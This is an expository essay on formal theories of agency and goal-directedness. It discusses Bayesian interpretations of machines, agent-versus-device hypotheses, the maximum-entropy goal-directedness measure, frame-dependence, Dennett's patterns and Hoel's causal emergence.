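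A real counter has a maximum and a minimum value, say 3 and −3. Once the count is 3, another reading of 1 leaves it there, although the odds in favour of 1 should rise from 729 to 6,561. The resulting error in the probability is only about 0.001. But after ten readings of 1 and then four of 0, the count is −1 and the machine guesses 0, while the correct odds are still 531,441 to 1 in favour of 1. Such a run of readings is rare, so the machine still guesses well, but it fails the test.

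Most real systems would fail for similar reasons, because they have limited memory and round their numbers. Biehl and Virgo's definition doesn't cover approximate Bayesian reasoning, and they say they made their assumptions for precision, not because they find them realistic for living things.

The test is also trivial for any deterministic machine to pass, including the limited counter and a rock. We can interpret the hidden world as a copy of the machine that changes state exactly as the machine does on every input. We can then interpret the machine as being certain of the copy's state and rewarded for whatever output it actually gives in that state. Under this interpretation, the machine's beliefs are always correct and its actions are always optimal.

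### Why consistency is not enough

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reach a similar result while describing a system only by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. They imagine a world that receives the system's actions, returns sensor readings, and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't see. The system counts as rational in that world if no other behaviour would give a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

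Every system is rational in some such world. If success is impossible, for instance, all behaviour is equally good. Requiring that the system's behaviour be the only optimal one excludes such cases, but every deterministic system still qualifies, because we can imagine a world in which the first departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. Only random behaviour fails the stricter requirement, because whenever it is optimal, so are the deterministic behaviours it mixes. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the full mathematical treatment.

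So we cannot detect agents by looking for behaviour that only a goal could explain. The stricter requirement even wrongly excludes some sensible agents with limited memory. Suppose a driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off leads to the first exit, and never turning off misses both. Turning off with probability 1/2 at each exit succeeds one time in four, which is the best a driver without memory can do. McGregor and colleagues show that for a problem of this kind, we can't attribute to the optimal driver beliefs that update in the way their theory requires.

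Their update rule is unusual even for agents with perfect memory. Suppose an agent succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 and enters situation X, and otherwise enters situation Y, but can't tell which one it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Ordinary Bayesian updating would make the agent 90% confident that it is in X, which favours A. But an agent that wants at least one success should choose B, since it has already succeeded if it is in X. We must therefore attribute to it beliefs conditioned on not having succeeded yet, even when it probably has.

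McGregor and colleagues' theory specifies which beliefs and goals we may attribute to a system but not which attributions are better, which they regard as a limitation. They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does, and they suspect that limits on the agent's reasoning may help rule out such explanations.

### Agent or device?

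Orseau and colleagues do rank descriptions. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device hypothesis gives a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent hypothesis gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what is best for it. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all device hypotheses, and M_g the same for agent hypotheses. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

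P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Suppose M_g is 2⁻¹⁰ and M_d is 2⁻¹⁴. The behaviour is then 16 times as likely under the agent hypotheses, and the probability that the system is an agent is 16/17, or about 94 per cent.

The averages can weight hypotheses by simplicity as AIXI does, giving a weight of 2^(−ℓ) to a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to describe. This is how the method handles the rock. Suppose a 14-bit rule predicts a system perfectly. The hypothesis that the system has the goal of doing exactly what this rule prescribes also predicts it perfectly, but its description is longer because it has to include the rule. If it takes 18 bits and we consider no other hypotheses, the probability that the system is an agent is 1/17.

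These weights also create a problem if we allow every computable device, because one such device stores a goal and calculates the best way to reach it. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of a general planning program to the description. If that program is c bits long, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about 2^c to 1, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But if agents are not penalised for the time they spend planning, everything may then look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty on the length of goals to compensate.

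They tested a simpler version on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it, while an agent wants to reach one of the balloons. The table shows some of their results converted to bits, where fewer bits mean a better prediction. Assigning equal probability to each of the four directions would take 2 bits per step.

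| Behaviour | Steps | As a device | As an agent | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| running in circles | 25 | 26 | 54 | 50 |
| reaching the blue balloon by a slow route | 66 | 121 | 104 | 132 |
| moving at random | 100 | 204 | 208 | 200 |

The second row shows that an agent need not be efficient, since the shortest route to the blue balloon would have taken 36 steps. In the third row, the formula gives a 92 per cent probability that the system is a device, but both descriptions are worse than guessing. Dennett's test would find no pattern of either kind, but a method that compares only two hypotheses has to favour one of them.

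The result also depends on which kinds of agent we consider. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. Describing its path takes 93 bits if we treat the triangle as a device, 133 if we treat it as an agent with a fixed goal, and only 44 if we treat it as an agent whose goal can change.

### Scoring how goal-directed something is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts a system's decisions compared with guessing. For a utility function U and a policy π, the maximum-entropy goal-directedness is

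MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

The sum is over the decisions D, where Pa_D is what each decision can depend on and |D| is the number of choices. The maximum is over policies π′ that are the most random at each attainable level of expected utility. Using these policies assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it pursues U, and allows for incompetent agents as well as perfect ones.

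In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting π′ also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. This prediction's average log loss is 0.72 bits per decision, compared with 1 bit for guessing, so the score is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 with the natural logarithms used in the paper. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum, and so would one that always avoided it, because the measure doesn't depend on whether a system raises or lowers its utility.

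A score of zero means that the goal predicts the decisions no better than guessing does. The score is always zero if the system acts completely at random or can't affect U. It is also zero if U is constant, which rules out the empty goal that satisfies other definitions. Perfectly predictable behaviour can also score zero. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time and scores zero for wanting cheese, but it scores a full bit for wanting to be on the left.

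When we don't know the goal, we can take the highest score over a set of possible utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that we suspect of trying to influence a user's preferences in some unknown way. Here the set must include only utilities that depend on those preferences. If we allow every utility function, including those that reward particular decisions, any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, for the same reason as in McGregor and colleagues' theorem.

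The rock's score depends on what we count as its choices. If it has only one option, it scores zero for every goal because there is nothing to guess. But if we treat a rolling rock as choosing among four directions at each step, and it always takes the steepest way down, it scores 2 bits per step for the goal of being lower. Newton's laws predict its path just as well, but the score only measures how much better the goal predicts the path than random guessing does. A high score is therefore evidence against randomness, but we still need a comparison with device explanations to decide whether the goal is worth mentioning.

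*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) scores a policy by comparing two methods of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. The score is the policy's probability under the more goal-directed method divided by its probability under the other. If these are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁴, the score is 16, the same ratio as in the comparison of agents with devices. The choice of the less goal-directed method matters as much here as the choice of devices did in that comparison.

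### What depends on the frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. They divide an account of agency by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions, and argue that checking any of them requires a prior choice. Together, these choices make up a "reference frame".

- *Individuality*: an agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or not, depending on what they are doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
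- *Source of action*: an agent's actions originate in the agent. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it seems not to act. In a causal model, which parts count as the source depends on the variables we include.
- *Normativity*: an agent has goals. Since a utility of zero fits any behaviour, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
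- *Adaptivity*: an agent's outputs respond to its inputs. A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change of action counts, but not if adapting requires a change in the rule.

Whether something is an agent therefore depends on the frame too, they conclude, because agency requires all four.

The examples make a good case that each condition depends on the frame, but this doesn't by itself show that agency does. Suppose a toy has two plausible frames, and it is the source of its actions but not adaptive in one, and adaptive but not the source of its actions in the other. The toy isn't an agent in either frame, even though both properties vary between them. Some systems might also count as agents in every plausible frame. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to future work.

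### Does this make agency arbitrary?

Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger may be at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but this doesn't make speed arbitrary. Physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames, but agency has no such rule. If every frame were equally good, one person could call a rock an agent, another could deny it, and neither would be mistaken. Whether agency is arbitrary in this sense depends on whether we have good reasons to reject some frames.

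The complexity of an interpretation can be one reason to reject it. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation that links them. We could interpret the jiggling molecules of a rock as a game of chess by pairing each successive state with a move, but the pairing would have to list every move itself, and the rock would contribute nothing. For the computer in the Game of Life, a single code translates streams of gliders into moves for every game.

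How simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used to describe it. Odds of 16 to 1 would become even in a language where every goal took 4 more bits to describe. If we compare only a limited set of hypotheses, more evidence can outweigh the effect of the language. Each decision by the mouse that likes cheese gives an average of 0.28 bits of evidence against guessing, so about 15 decisions make up for the 4 bits. The choice of language remains decisive only when the evidence stops growing, as it does when we compare agents with devices and allow every computable device.

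Requiring predictive success also rules out many frames. Dennett's test is whether somebody could get rich by betting on a pattern. People do well by betting on what others want and believe, whereas astrologers have made money only by selling their patterns. But more than one pattern can pass this test. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Their predictions usually agree, but Brown expects her to order the steak and Jones expects the lobster. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and neither can find a way to predict her better. Dennett holds that both patterns are then equally real and that no deeper fact decides between them, even when they disagree about far more serious decisions.

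Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the intentional level relates to physical ones. The formal theories answer part of the second objection, since Biehl and Virgo's map from machine states to beliefs relates the two levels exactly. But the indeterminacy remains, because a system can have many such maps.

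According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett argued that even an alien able to compute every nearby physical process would miss something real if it never took the intentional stance. He was replying to an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick about whether only beings with limited computing power need that stance. The definition by length partly supports Dennett, because a short description exists whether or not anyone needs it. But the length of a description also depends on what it has to describe. For example, the rules of chess and the present position reveal a lot about the computer's next move but very little about its individual cells.

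We therefore have to specify a purpose by saying what we want to predict. Dennett mentions an insect-eating bird that tracks individual insects and an anteater that treats a patch of ground as containing more or less ant. Neither is mistaken, because they hunt differently. But a purpose doesn't make every description acceptable. A nautical chart of the Maine coast helps someone sailing there more than a road map of Kansas does. An engineer repairing a thermostat needs its wiring diagram, while a guest who wants to know whether the bedroom will be warm needs only its setting. Saying that a rock wants to be a rock doesn't help with either purpose.

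Even with all of these restrictions, there is still some disagreement about whether a thermostat is an agent, because the two descriptions are about equally short and predict the same things. The answer is much more stable for rocks and people. Agency is then relative to a frame, but whether a frame is simple and predicts well for a given purpose is a matter of fact.

### Do agents have causal power of their own?

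The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a stronger claim than Dennett. His 2018 essay *Agent Above, Atom Below* argues that agents causally emerge from their microphysics, so a coarse description can capture more causal influence than a detailed one. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) is his most recent development of the theory.

The original measure, effective information, is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next one when we set the current state at random, with every state equally likely. Suppose a night watchman is either on patrol or asleep, and never switches between the two. On patrol he is cheerful, bored or worried, and each hour his mood is redrawn at random, with all three equally likely. The detailed model therefore has four states. The next state is equally likely to be any of them, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which state we set leaves 1.19 bits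 on average, because we still can't predict his mood if he is on patrol. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits.

A coarse model with two states, on patrol and asleep, predicts the next state perfectly and has 1 bit of effective information. On this measure, the coarse level has more causal influence than the detailed one.

However, the two figures come from different experiments. We put the watchman to sleep a quarter of the time in the detailed model and half the time in the coarse one. If we also put him to sleep half the time in the detailed model, and divide the other half equally among the three moods, its figure is 1 bit as well. By the data-processing inequality, the coarse model can have the higher figure only if the interventions on the two models differ, as they do when we make the states of each model equally likely. A defender of the measure can reply that the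 coarse experiment is the natural one, because nobody who wakes a watchman or puts him to sleep chooses his mood. That may be a good reason to use the coarse model, but it again depends on our purpose.

*A macro agent and its actions* (2020) defends a related view using an artificial agent made of 72 deterministic logic gates, which the paper groups into seven larger units. We know exactly how the gates are connected, and the paper grants that the behaviour of the seven units depends entirely on them. But it argues that if the agent, its choice and its action are all large-scale causal structures, we can't explain in purely reductionist terms why the agent chose one action over another.

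Rovelli agrees with defenders of such "top-down" causation that values, memories and rules can explain a choice. But he argues that two situations can't differ in their values, memories or rules without also differing in their microphysics. If the high-level description isn't enough to predict the choice, the microphysics determines the rest, so he sees no need for an additional cause.

This reply works against a cause that acts independently of the microphysics, but neither the watchman nor the 72 gates require such a cause. The more modest claim that beliefs and goals are causes doesn't require the coarse level to do better than the detailed one. Dennett considers a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. It would draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what people can understand from it would affect the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. We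 can test this by putting up different signs, and he thinks finding such a difference is enough to establish a cause.
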